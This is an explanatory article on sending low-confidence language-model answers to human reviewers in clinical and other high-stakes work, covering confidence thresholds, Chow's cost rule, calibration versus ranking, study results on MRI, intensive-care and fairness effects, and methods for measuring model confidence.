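# Sending low-confidence cases to humans: language models in clinical and other high-stakes work

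## How a confidence threshold decides which cases a person reviews

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict, and so write, text. It can read a clinic note and propose a drug, or read a case file and propose a decision, but it gets some cases wrong. Many systems therefore act on the model's answer only when its *confidence score* is high enough, and pass the remaining cases to a person, which is called *deferral*. A confidence score is a number that accompanies an answer and should rise with the chance that the answer is right. Letting a model answer only some cases, usually those whose score clears a threshold, is called *selective prediction*, and older work uses the term "reject option".

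Rajesh, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care*, built a system of this kind for children with epilepsy in Uganda, where specialists are scarce. A language model reads the notes from a child's clinic visits and proposes a set of anti-seizure drugs. Its first choice agreed with the treating physician's prescription at 70% of visits in one group of patients and 75% in another, which is too low for anyone to act on unchecked. On the half of the cases with the highest confidence scores, though, the system reached 95% precision, and on the top quarter 99%. The other cases would go to a specialist. (A right answer here is one that matches what the physician prescribed, which need not be the best treatment.)

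### One case through the pipeline

Suppose a child's seizures have returned while the child is taking a first drug. The clinic's software sends the notes to a language model, which recommends adding a second drug. The software then obtains a confidence score for that answer, say 0.91, and compares it with a threshold the clinic set beforehand, say 0.95. Because the score is below the threshold, the software defers and the case joins a specialist's queue. If the score had been 0.96, the answer would have taken effect without anyone reviewing it first.

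Most of the difficulty is in obtaining the confidence score, which can be done in different ways. The easiest is to have the model state its confidence in its reply. In *Answer or Defer?*, Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) showed slices of brain MRI scans to eight vision-language models, which are language models that also take images. Each model had to say whether the slice showed a tumor or gross abnormality and give a confidence from 0 to 100. A case counted as deferred if the reply was "unsure" or the software could not extract an answer from it. Rajesh and colleagues instead ran each case through several versions of the instructions that their system had learned, and used the weighted agreement among the answers as the score.

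A third source of confidence scores is the record of past human decisions. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) describes a model that sorts cancer patients' treatment histories into successive lines of therapy. Each case's score reflects how often physicians had decided similar cases and how much they agreed. In a simulation, sending the lowest-scoring cases to physicians first reduced the remaining error to 5% with 28% less review than ranking cases by the model's self-reported confidence, and 46% less than reviewing them in random order.

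Ordinary code outside the model usually compares the model's confidence with the threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes an attempt to remove this external step by training a model to answer or abstain according to a confidence target written in the prompt.

### Coverage and selective risk

Two numbers describe what a given threshold does. *Coverage* is the share of all cases in which the system accepts the model's answer. *Selective risk* is the error rate among the accepted answers only. For a threshold t:

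coverage(t) = (answers with confidence ≥ t) ÷ (all cases)

selective risk(t) = (wrong answers with confidence ≥ t) ÷ (answers with confidence ≥ t)

Suppose a model answers 1,000 invented cases and gets 150 of them wrong. Two possible thresholds give the following.

| Threshold | Accepted | Wrong among accepted | Coverage | Selective risk | Deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 700 | 42 | 70% | 6% | 300 |
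| 0.95 | 400 | 8 | 40% | 2% | 600 |

Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.95 adds 300 reviews and defers 34 more wrong answers, or about nine reviews for each error. Of the 600 answers deferred at 0.95, 458 were right. The eight wrong answers still accepted at 0.95 are 2% of the accepted cases but 0.8% of all cases, and the second figure is the whole system's error rate only if the reviewers make no mistakes. Reviewers do make mistakes, and in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) found that clinicians who learn that a model has withheld its answer decide somewhat differently than they would with no model.

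Both numbers depend on the incoming cases as well as the model. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues tried every threshold on scans from patients treated for glioma, a brain tumor. No threshold for any of the eight models left a set of accepted answers with 5% or fewer errors, even though the researchers could choose the threshold after seeing which answers were right. With a 10% error limit, one model's answers could be accepted for 24.4% of the slices, and the other models' for at most 2.5%. On scans of healthy volunteers, by contrast, InternVL2.5-8B met the 5% target without deferring any cases. It rarely answers "tumor", so it makes few errors on healthy brains, but it missed more than half of the lesions in the glioma patients.

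In the same experiment, most of the models also gave hundreds of slices an identical confidence, such as 0.90. A threshold can only accept or defer all of those slices together, so although it can be set to any value, it may offer only a few different ways to divide the cases between the model and a human reviewer.

### Chow's rule: where to put the threshold

In his classic paper *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), the engineer C. K. Chow derived the best rule for a recognition system that may decline to answer. In the simplest version of the argument, accepting a wrong answer carries a loss C, a review carries a loss r, and the model's answer has probability p of being right. This version assumes that accepting a right answer carries no loss and that the reviewer gets the case right.

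Accepting the answer then costs (1 − p) × C on average, and reviewing it costs r. Accepting is cheaper when

(1 − p) × C < r, which is the same as p > 1 − r/C.

If a wrong answer costs C = 100 and a review costs r = 5, the threshold is 1 − 5/100 = 0.95. Accepting an answer with a 97% chance of being right costs 3 on average, which is less than a review. Accepting one with a 90% chance costs 10 on average, twice as much as a review. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so both can be measured in dollars or both in minutes.

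At these prices, the threshold of 0.80 in the table costs 42 × 100 for errors plus 300 × 5 for reviews, or 5,700. The threshold of 0.95 costs 800 for errors plus 3,000 for reviews, or 3,800. Reviewing all 1,000 cases without a model would cost 5,000, which is less than the total at 0.80, even though the 6% error rate at that threshold might seem acceptable.

Applying the rule requires knowing only whether the chance that an answer is correct is above or below the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which r/C is 0.2, so the threshold is 0.8. The decision is then the same whether the true chance is above 0.88 or above 0.96. The rule also limits the error rate if the probabilities are exact, because each accepted answer then has at most an r/C chance of being wrong. Selective risk in the example therefore cannot exceed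 20%.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) applies the same algebra to grading language models. It proposes telling a model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and giving it 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know", and −t/(1 − t) for a mistake. At t = 0.9, a mistake loses nine points, so answering raises the model's expected score exactly when its chance of being right is above 0.9.

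Chow's rule can also run backwards, turning a threshold that somebody has already chosen into the price they have implicitly put on an error. *Pinocchio* (2026) simulates a medical service in which high-scoring answers go straight to the patient, middling ones to a nurse and low-scoring ones to a physician, at assumed prices of $0.50, $10 and $25 per question. At a threshold of 0.9, coverage was 27% and 4.1% of the accepted answers were wrong. Leave the nurse aside, and 0.9 is the right threshold only if a wrong answer does about $250 of damage. That seems low for medical advice. At $10,000 per error the threshold would be roughly 0.9975, and it is doubtful that many answers would clear it. (The simulation used benchmark questions and is no clinical study, as *Pinocchio* itself stresses.)

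Often nobody can put a number on the burden of handing a case to a person. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of an autopilot that hands control back to the driver. An operator can set a threshold without that number in two ways, both described in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010). The operator can fix the tolerable error rate and let the model handle as many cases as that allows, or fix the coverage, which is the share of cases the model handles, and make the error rate as low as possible. The second method suits a clinic whose specialists have time for only 300 cases in every 1,000. That clinic would use the 0.80 threshold in the table, even if weighing errors against reviews favored a different one.

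### From character recognition to language models

Chow first studied the problem in 1957, for machines that read printed characters, and returned to it in 1970. Both papers assume that the underlying probabilities are fully known. Also in 1970, Martin Hellman added rejection rules to a method that classifies a case by its nearest known neighbors. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) traces the field to the two 1970 papers. For decades afterwards, most researchers in the field worked on fitting a reject option to one learning method after another.

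El-Yaniv and Wiener studied the whole curve of risk against coverage and asked which points on it any learner could reach. Some of their results concern zero error in a setting without noise. A learner that chooses from a finite list of possible rules can achieve zero error by declining every case on which the rules that fit the data disagree, and with enough data it declines few cases. For some infinite families of rules, guaranteeing zero error can require declining every case.

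Geifman and El-Yaniv then applied the idea to deep neural networks. They used image classifiers rather than language models, and the score was the network's largest output. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, they could answer almost 60% of the cases and guarantee with 99.9% probability that the right label was missing from the network's top five guesses in at most 2% of those answered. They pointed out that for this purpose the score only has to rank the cases correctly, so it need not be a true probability.

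All of this work assigns a fixed penalty, or none, to rejecting a case. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (2024) explains that a later line of research, learning to defer, generalizes this approach by sending the case to a human expert instead of applying a set penalty. The best cases to defer then depend on both where the model performs poorly and where the expert performs well.

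### When the score is wrong

Chow's rule uses p, the true probability that an answer is right, but the software has only the model's confidence score. Suppose a model gives a batch of answers a score of 0.97, but only 80% of them are right. A threshold of 0.95 accepts them all, and nothing in the pipeline raises an alarm. If an error costs 100 and a review costs 5, each accepted answer costs 0.20 × 100 = 20 on average, while the operator, relying on the score, expects 0.03 × 100 = 3. Over 1,000 such answers, the total cost is 20,000, compared with 5,000 if a person had reviewed them all.

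Engineers knew of this weakness well before language models. In *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000), Fumera, Roli and Giacinto showed that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and they proposed a separate threshold for each class of answer. A gate can work poorly because its scores differ from the real success rate (poor calibration) or, separately, because they don't sort right answers from wrong ones well (poor ranking).

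*Just how sure are you?* (2026) tested MedGemma, a medical vision-language model, on questions about medical images. The original model deferred 0.1% of cases and caught practically none of its errors. After training aimed at its confidence, it deferred 10.6% of cases at the same threshold. Nine in ten of those were real errors, and they made up 49.8% of all its errors. These figures imply that about 11% of the answers it did not defer were still wrong.

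One possible cause of such overconfidence is *post-training*, which turns a model that has learned to predict text into an assistant. Its stages are instruction tuning (practice on requests paired with good replies), preference training (which shifts the model toward replies that people or other models prefer) and reinforcement learning (which strengthens behavior that scores well on a task). Here, an *aligned model* means one that has been through post-training, whether or not its values are good. None of these stages need reward honest confidence, and Kalai and colleagues argue that common training objectives reward guessing over admitting uncertainty.

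### Hard stops, severity and universal review

Many systems send cases to people without using a confidence score and are easy to mistake for confidence gates. A pilot in Utah contains three such designs. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lets Doctronic use its AI system to renew existing prescriptions.

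Some limits in Utah's Doctronic agreement are *hard stops*, fixed rules that apply whatever the model's answer. The system may renew only drugs on a set list, and never controlled substances. If a prescription database shows a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a licensed provider. Other limits depend on *severity*: a physician takes over when the patient's situation looks too complex or suggests a complication from the drug. The agreement's "predetermined safety thresholds" apply to this clinical complexity, and the document mentions no confidence score. The agreement also requires *universal review* at first. For the first 250 patients, a physician checks every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, physicians check every decision afterwards, and from then on they check a monthly sample of 5–10%. About three months after launch, the pilot was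 still in the first of these phases, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page.

In Chow's rule, severity affects C, the cost of being wrong, while confidence is represented by p. The two can vary independently, since how dangerous a case is doesn't determine how hard it is for the model. One way to combine them is to raise C for severe cases. Raising it from 100 to 1,000 moves the threshold from 0.95 to 0.995. A hard stop is equivalent to a threshold that no score can reach, and universal review applies that threshold to every case.

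A hard stop on opioids doesn't use the confidence score, so it works just as well when the model is badly overconfident. But it catches only the cases someone thought to list. If the model misreads a note about an ordinary blood-pressure drug, the renewal passes the list, and only a confidence gate or a reviewer could stop it. Reviewing accepted cases, or even a sample of them, also measures selective risk in use, which a gate cannot do. A gate alone sends people only the deferred cases, so errors in the accepted ones go unnoticed until someone checks or a patient is harmed.

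## Calibration and ranking: what a threshold needs from a confidence score

Two models that make equally many mistakes can differ greatly in how useful their confidence scores are for choosing cases for human review. *OmniMed-Jev* (Tang and Chen, 2026) describes two such models, one that stays confident on the images it gets wrong and one that becomes less confident. Only the second helps anyone decide which images to look at again. It has better *ranking ability*, meaning that its right answers tend to have higher scores than its wrong ones. *Calibration* is a separate property: of the answers to which a calibrated model gives 90% confidence, 90% are right. Calibration lets an operator work out a threshold from costs, as Chow's rule does, but a threshold is worth using only if the scores also tend to rank right answers above wrong ones.

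### Measuring the two properties

The usual measure of calibration is *expected calibration error* (ECE). It sorts N answers into M bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ ÷ N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

where nₘ is the number of answers in bin m. A *reliability diagram* plots the same bins, with confidence along the bottom and accuracy up the side. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal and an overconfident model's points lie below it.

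The usual measure of ranking is the *area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (AUROC), which has a simple meaning:

AUROC = P(a random right answer has a higher score than a random wrong one)

Ties count as half. A score of 1 means that every right answer outranks every wrong one, and 0.5 is guessing.

This example again uses 1,000 invented cases, with 150 wrong answers. An error costs 100 and a review costs 5, so Chow's threshold is 0.95. Model A gives every answer a confidence of 0.85. Model B gives 0.99 to 800 answers, of which 792 are right, and 0.97 to the other 200, of which only 58 are right. The last column shows Model B after each score is replaced with the actual accuracy of the answers that received it.

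| | Model A | Model B | Model B, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | 0.85 | 0.99 and 0.97 | 0.99 and 0.29 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.136 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Accepted at 0.95 | 0 | 1,000 | 800 |
| Cost at 0.95 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 1,800 |
| Lowest cost at any threshold | 5,000 | 1,800 | 1,800 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, and Chow's rule correctly sends every case to review, so the clinic gains nothing from the model. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) makes the same point with a constant confidence of 0.7. Model B is overconfident, and the threshold calculated from the costs accepts all of its errors, which makes the total cost three times that of having no model. A threshold of 0.98 would have caught 142 of the 150 errors with 200 reviews, but it could not have been found from the costs alone, because labeled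 cases are needed to see where the errors lie.

Overconfidence like Model B's is common in aligned models because instruction tuning and preference training tend to worsen calibration even as they raise accuracy.

ECE depends on how the bins are drawn. Ten equal bins would put 0.97 and 0.99 together and show Model B as a single point below the diagonal, hiding the fact that nearly all its errors have the lower score. AUROC counts every pair of answers, including pairs scored far below any threshold a clinic would use, but a gate with a strict error limit depends on the few answers with the highest scores.

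A model can answer accurately and still rank its answers poorly by confidence. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, studied 84 image classifiers, not language models. One of them, EfficientNet-V2-XL, classified photographs very accurately, yet no threshold brought its selective risk (the error rate on the cases it answers) below 5%, and at low coverage a stricter threshold raised it. They then computed confidence differently from the same network outputs, without retraining, which changed the ranking of the answers but not the answers themselves. The network could then reach a 2% error rate while answering 55.3% of the cases.

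### What recalibration can and cannot change

The most widely used repair for overconfidence is *temperature scaling*. A network gives each possible answer j a raw score zⱼ, and a formula turns these raw scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides them all by a number T first:

pⱼ = exp(zⱼ ÷ T) ÷ Σₖ exp(zₖ ÷ T)

A T above 1 pulls the probabilities closer together and so lowers the model's confidence. Engineers choose T by fitting it to labeled cases.

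Recalibration can cut ECE a great deal without changing the options available to the gate. Let s be the original score and f any strictly increasing correction, meaning that a higher score always stays higher. Then s ≥ t exactly when f(s) ≥ f(t). The cases that passed a threshold of t before the correction are the same cases that pass a threshold of f(t) after it, so the available combinations of coverage and selective risk stay the same. Correcting Model B lowers 0.97 to 0.29 and brings ECE to zero, but a threshold can still only accept all the answers, the same 800, or none. The correction helps because a threshold of 0.95 now accepts just those 800. Recalibration is therefore worth doing when the ranking is good, but it can't fix a gate when the ranking is bad. Statistical methods that certify a threshold's error rate have the same limit if they use the same score, because they can only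 choose among the same sets of cases.

With two possible answers, temperature scaling preserves the ranking of cases by confidence, because confidence depends only on the difference between the two raw scores. With three or more, it can change the ranking slightly, as Rabanser and Papernot (2025) point out in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* Suppose one case has raw scores of 2, 1 and −8, and another has 2, 0 and 0. At temperature T = 1, their top answers have probabilities of 0.73 and 0.79, so the second case ranks higher. At T = 2, the probabilities are 0.62 and 0.58, so the first ranks higher. Rabanser and Papernot expect only modest gains from such swaps. They advise against corrections that replace a whole range of scores with one value, since the resulting ties destroy the order within that range.

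They also propose measuring the gap between a model's accuracy on the cases it accepts and the accuracy a perfect ranking would give. If a model is right on 85% of cases, a perfect ranking would let it accept 85% of all cases without error, so the ideal accuracy at 80% coverage is 100%. Model B reaches 99%, and Model A, whose ties have to be broken at random, reaches 85%. In their experiments with image classifiers on photographs, temperature scaling consistently lowered ECE but left this gap largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks narrowed it most, because averaging can reorder the cases.

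### Brain scans: confidence that follows the answer

In the brain MRI study by Sabbaghziarani and colleagues, a confidence threshold failed because the scores did not reliably rank correct answers above wrong ones. The study used 3,888 slices. Of these, 1,206 came from 150 patients treated for glioma, and 840 of those showed a lesion or treatment-related change that annotators had outlined. The other 2,682 came from 100 healthy volunteers. The study tested eight open-weight vision-language models, which anyone can download. Six were instruction-tuned models, one of them trained further on medical data, and two were reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering.

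None of the models was good at the task. The best reached a balanced accuracy of 0.66 on the glioma patients. This measure averages the share of lesions found and the share of clear slices recognized, so guessing scores 0.5. The models' stated confidence did not reflect their poor performance. MedGemma-4B, the medical model, reported an average confidence of 0.95 but missed more than half of the lesions.

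Every gate therefore failed at the 5% limit on the glioma patients. At 10%, only Gemma-4-12B kept about a quarter of the slices. At 20%, Qwen3.6-27B could keep 57.8% and Gemma-4-12B 48.3%. The failures at 5% are strong evidence because the researchers searched every threshold in hindsight, so neither a different threshold nor a strictly increasing recalibration could have helped. The figures at 10% and 20% are less secure, since a threshold picked in hindsight usually performs better on the data used to pick it than on new patients.

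To find out why the gates failed, the researchers split the covariance between confidence and correctness, which is positive when the two tend to rise together. Let c be the stated confidence, and let z be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Let q be the share of "tumor" answers, μ₁ and μ₀ the average confidence on "tumor" and "no tumor" answers, and PPV and NPV the shares of those two kinds of answer that are right. Then

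Cov(c, z) = q(1 − q)(μ₁ − μ₀)(PPV − NPV) + q Cov(c, z | "tumor") + (1 − q) Cov(c, z | "no tumor")

The first term compares the two answers. It is positive if the model is more confident when it gives the answer that is more often right in this group of patients. This can happen even if its confidence doesn't distinguish any mistaken "tumor" from a correct one. The remaining terms compare right and wrong cases of the same answer. Confidence would have to differ between those cases for a gate to do better than trusting one answer over the other.

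For Gemma-4-12B, confidence averaged 0.969 on correct "tumor" answers and 0.970 on mistaken ones. On "no tumor" answers it averaged 0.905 whether they were right or wrong. Practically all of the difference lay between the two answers, so the sign of the first term depended on who was in the scanner. Among the glioma patients, 83% of the model's "tumor" answers were right, and its error rates imply that about 44% of its "no tumor" answers were. PPV − NPV was therefore about 0.4, and higher confidence went with being right. Among the healthy volunteers, every "tumor" answer was wrong and every "no tumor" answer right, which makes PPV − NPV equal to −1. The correlation between confidence and correctness there was −0.82. It changed sign between the two groups for all eight models, though for some it was close to zero to begin with. (Confidence figures split by outcome existed for only four models,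 and some averages pooled both groups, so the researchers call this part of the analysis exploratory.)

If confidence mostly reflects which answer the model gave, a clinic could ignore it and accept every "tumor" answer. With a 20% error limit, that rule covered 51.9% of the glioma slices for Gemma-4-12B, slightly more than the best confidence threshold. For MedGemma-4B it covered 35.2%, while no confidence threshold could accept any slices within the limit. The rule failed for Qwen3.6-27B because just over 20% of its "tumor" answers were wrong, but a confidence threshold removed enough of the errors to meet the limit and keep most of those answers.

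The same analysis explains how validation on healthy brains can mislead. A healthy volunteer has no tumor to miss, so the only possible error is a false alarm, and a model that never answered "tumor" would get a perfect score. InternVL2.5-8B could therefore meet the 5% limit on healthy brains without deferring any cases. Qwen2.5-VL-7B raised false alarms on 16% of the healthy slices, so it met the 20% limit without deferring any. On the glioma patients, InternVL2.5-8B missed 58% of the slices with lesions and Qwen2.5-VL-7B missed 96%, so the gate looked safest for two of the models that missed the most.

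A confidence threshold tuned on one patient group may not suit another, even if both groups include people with tumors. When the researchers reweighted the glioma slices so that 10% showed a lesion instead of 70%, keeping each model's sensitivity and specificity fixed, the share of Gemma-4-12B's "tumor" answers that were wrong rose from 17% to 81%. The model is also more confident when it answers "tumor", so a threshold tuned in a cancer clinic could let these errors through without human review in a screening program. Nobody has tested this by carrying a threshold from one setting to the other.

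Stated confidence also did not indicate that small lesions were more likely to be missed. Qwen3.6-27B detected the largest lesions at nearly twice the rate of the smallest, but its average confidence varied only from 0.95 to 0.96.

The study's weak point is its labels, because annotators outlined lesions using several types of scan, while the model saw only one slice. A lesion might not be visible on that slice, so a reasonable answer could count as an error. The researchers therefore retested four models on large lesions and on clear slices far from any outline, and still no threshold met the 5% limit. They tested only the confidence that models stated, on one yes-or-no question. Confidence taken from a model's internal probabilities might do better.

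### Intensive care: a good average and a bad gate

*An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner, 2026) examines a failure that is hidden in the average over all patients. Its models are purpose-built classifiers, not language models. Each case paired an intensive-care patient's electronic record with a chest X-ray, and the models predicted which of 25 conditions the patient had. The rarest condition affected 6% of the 7,841 training cases and the most common affected 45%. One model used the record alone, another used the X-ray alone, and three combined the two. The gate deferred the predictions with the highest *entropy*, which for a yes-or-no question means those closest to 50%.

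AUROC has a different meaning in this study, where it is the chance that a patient with a condition receives a higher predicted probability than a patient without it. MedFuse, the best of the combined models, scored 0.739 when it answered every case. When it deferred uncertain cases, its score averaged over all thresholds fell to 0.705, although deferral should have raised it. The effect differed greatly by condition. For respiratory failure, present in 28% of the training cases, AUROC rose from 0.817 to 0.872. For acute cerebrovascular disease, which includes stroke and was present in 8%, it fell from 0.856 to 0.560, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

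Lechuga López and colleagues blame miscalibration that depends on the true diagnosis. MedFuse's overall ECE was only about 2 percentage points, but it was 49 points among patients who had the condition and 9 among those who did not. When a condition is rare, a confident "no" is nearly always right, and the many patients without it dominate the average. A patient who does have it may receive the same confident "no", and the gate lets that answer through. Across the 25 conditions, a larger calibration error among affected patients was associated with a worse result from the gate for all three combined models.

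The 49 points partly reflect how rare a condition is and how poorly the model detects it. One condition, "other upper respiratory disease", affected 6.3% of the training cases and had an error of 92 points among affected patients. A model that gave everyone a 6.3% chance would be calibrated overall, but would have an error of almost 94 points by the same measure. The study scored its gates by AUROC and a related measure rather than selective risk, which creates a similar problem. For a rare condition, the predictions nearest 50% include many of the affected patients whose risk the model has correctly raised. Deferring them leaves the clearly healthy patients and the affected patients it confidently missed, and among these AUROC can fall even when the error rate also falls.

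A training experiment gives the explanation some support. Giving rare positive cases more weight in MedFuse's training raised the gate's average AUROC from 0.705 to 0.764, although the gains for individual conditions were rarely statistically significant. It also worsened overall ECE from 2.08 to 4.88 points. Temperature scaling improved ECE slightly, to 1.97, but left the gate's AUROC at 0.705. Anyone choosing between these two versions by ECE would therefore have picked the one with the worse gate.

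Strong, Men and Noble (2025), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, ran into the same weakness of ECE with language models that read medical reports and defer uncertain ones. Most reports were negative for a given disorder, so most predictions fell into the lowest bins and decided the result. Their alternative replaces each bin's weight nₘ ÷ N with

(1 − γ) × nₘ ÷ N + γ ÷ M

where γ lies between 0 and 1. They used 0.3, which gives the sparsely filled bins more influence. This shows more clearly whether a predicted 80% chance of disease means 80%. It does little for a patient whose disease the model has put at 2%, because that patient is still one among hundreds in a bin that looks accurate.

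Neither the intensive-care study nor the brain MRI study tested a frontier closed model, so it is unclear whether the strongest systems rank their own answers better on such tasks. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the developers' reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

### When abstaining widens the gap between groups

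A gate can improve results on average while failing some patients, such as those with rare conditions. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found a more general version of this problem in five collections of photographs, X-rays and text. In one collection, a small early language model judged whether one sentence followed from another. Cutting coverage from 100% to 50% raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the group where the model did worst, and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst group. The gap between them grew from 12 points to 20, even though both groups gained. In a collection of celebrity photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell as the model abstained more.

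Jones and colleagues explain this using the *margin*, which is the model's confidence with a plus sign if the answer is right and a minus sign if it is wrong. A gate removes cases with margins near zero and keeps confident answers, whether right or wrong. Suppose the margins in one group follow a bell curve centered on 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and those in another group follow the same curve centered on −0.5. Without a gate, the model is right on 84% of the first group and 31% of the second. If the gate removes everything between −1 and 1, accuracy becomes 96% and 18%. Jones and colleagues proved that, for a broad family of symmetric curves, abstaining raises a group's accuracy if the model was already right on more than half of it and lowers it otherwise.

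Doctors often treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a model trained to detect the fluid on chest X-rays can learn to rely on the tube. It then does badly on patients who have the fluid but no tube, whom doctors may not yet have diagnosed or treated. For these patients, raising the threshold sometimes improved accuracy a little and sometimes reduced it.

Jones and colleagues reduced the problem by training models to do well on whichever group currently had the highest error. Abstaining then improved accuracy in every group. The method requires a group label for each training example, which hospitals don't always have.

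A group can also lose out by having more of its cases deferred. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) describes the result as two tracks, in which some people get a decision made with the model's help, while those whose predictions are uncertain get one from an unaided human. Whether the second track is worse depends on the humans. Deferral rates do not always differ between groups. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) examined models that predict how students will answer questions, with thresholds set to abstain on 20% of cases. Abstention was between 19% and 22% for every gender category, but it rose with age, from 15–18% among younger pupils to 22–29% among older ones. A school that wanted equal rates would need a separate threshold for each age group.

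No standard way to check any of this yet exists for medical images. According to *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), existing fairness benchmarks compare models' performance across patient groups but do not cover deferral.

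## How a language model's confidence is measured

The brain MRI study tested one kind of confidence score, the percentage a model writes in its reply. Software can also compute a score from the probabilities behind the model's words, from how much its answers vary when it is asked the same question several times, or from its internal activity. The same answer can get a high score from one method and a low score from another. The methods also differ in how much computation and access to the model they need.

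### Token probabilities

A language model writes one *token* (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. If a prompt asks only for the letter of the answer to a four-option question, software can read the probabilities of the four letters. Suppose they are 0.56 for A, 0.14 for B, 0.07 for C and 0.03 for D, and the remaining 0.20 goes to tokens that are not answers. Dividing A's probability by the four letters' total of 0.80 gives A a confidence of 0.70. This score requires no extra computation by the model, but the model's interface has to return the probabilities.

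Longer answers are harder to score. Multiplying the token probabilities penalizes length. At 0.95 per token, a five-token answer scores 0.77 and a 20-token answer scores 0.36. Taking the geometric mean of the probabilities removes that effect but can hide a low probability on the one token that matters. If the name of the drug has a probability of 0.30 and the other 19 tokens have 0.99 each, the mean is still 0.93.

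As Tang and Chen point out, a token probability also describes the wording rather than the decision. "Give amoxicillin" and "start amoxicillin" are the same decision, so the decision's probability is split between them. One remedy is to list the permitted answers, compute the probability of each and rescale the results to sum to one. Tang and Chen did this for a medical image model they had trained to write out its answers. On a blood cell counting task, the count this method ranked highest was wrong in all 126 cases, although the counts the model wrote were off by only about two on average.

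Confidence is harder to measure in reasoning models, because the steps before the final answer letter may already have made that letter almost certain. Even so, *Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2026) found that scores based on the final answer alone were more reliable than scores based on the whole text, including the reasoning.

### Asking the model about its answer

*Stated confidence* can be measured from the model's text output alone. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) had each model answer a question and explain its answer, then sent the question and answer back and asked for a certainty score from 0 to 100. Other researchers ask for the answer and the score in one reply, which takes one fewer call to the model.

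A model's stated confidence need not match its token probabilities. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) compared the two on four-option questions with the right answer removed. Llama-3-8B's stated confidence averaged 0.97, while the letters it chose had an average probability of 0.28, barely above the 0.25 of a blind guess. For GPT-4o the two averages were close, at 0.86 and 0.88.

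A hybrid method asks the model whether a given answer is correct and reads the probabilities of the two possible replies:

p = P(YES) ÷ (P(YES) + P(NO))

One way to measure confidence is to ask a model whether a proposed answer is correct, then divide the probability it gives to YES by the combined probability of YES and NO. If YES has a probability of 0.72 and NO has 0.08, the confidence is 0.90. Kadavath and colleagues studied this signal in 2022, and *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (Fanconi and van der Schaar, 2025) uses it to decide which questions a small model should pass on. The method gives one number for an answer of any length, and the model that checks the answer can be larger than the one that wrote it.

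Checking an answer costs less than producing one because generating tokens costs more than reading them. Fanconi and van der Schaar estimate the cost as the model's size times (tokens read + 5 × tokens written). For a question of 200 tokens and an answer of 300, answering with a model of size 8 costs 8 × (200 + 1,500) = 13,600 units. To check an existing answer, the same model reads 500 tokens and writes one, which costs 8 × (500 + 5) = 4,040 units.

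### Agreement and semantic entropy

Software can also ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness switched on, and count how often the answers agree. If four of five answers name the same drug, the confidence is 0.8. This works with any model that returns text, but five answers cost five times as much as one.

Counting is simple for multiple-choice letters. In free text, two answers can differ in every word and mean the same thing, so *semantic entropy* groups the answers by meaning first. Suppose a clinician asks which antibiotic to give a child with pneumonia, and the model produces these five answers:

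| Sample | Answer | Group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start amoxicillin. | amoxicillin |
| 2 | Oral amoxicillin. | amoxicillin |
| 3 | I would give azithromycin. | azithromycin |
| 4 | Amoxicillin is the first choice. | amoxicillin |
| 5 | Azithromycin. | azithromycin |

A second model can do the grouping by checking whether each answer implies the other. The entropy then measures how evenly the samples spread over the groups:

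H = −Σ p ln p = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4) = 0.67

where p is the share of samples in each group. If all five answers had named amoxicillin, H would be 0. If they had named five different drugs, it would be ln 5, or 1.61. Without the grouping, the example would also score 1.61, because no two answers use the same words. A high entropy means low confidence, so the gate defers cases above a chosen value.

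Five samples can produce only seven different values of the entropy H, which leaves few places to set a threshold. The method also cannot detect an error that the model repeats in every sample, since five identical wrong answers have an entropy of 0.

### Probes

A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. Engineers run the model on questions with known answers, save the activations h at the end of each answer, and label the answer 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. They then choose weights w and a constant b so that σ(w·h + b) predicts the label, where σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A finished probe adds almost no computation per case. Building one requires labeled cases and access to the model's activations. A probe fitted to one kind of question may do worse on another.

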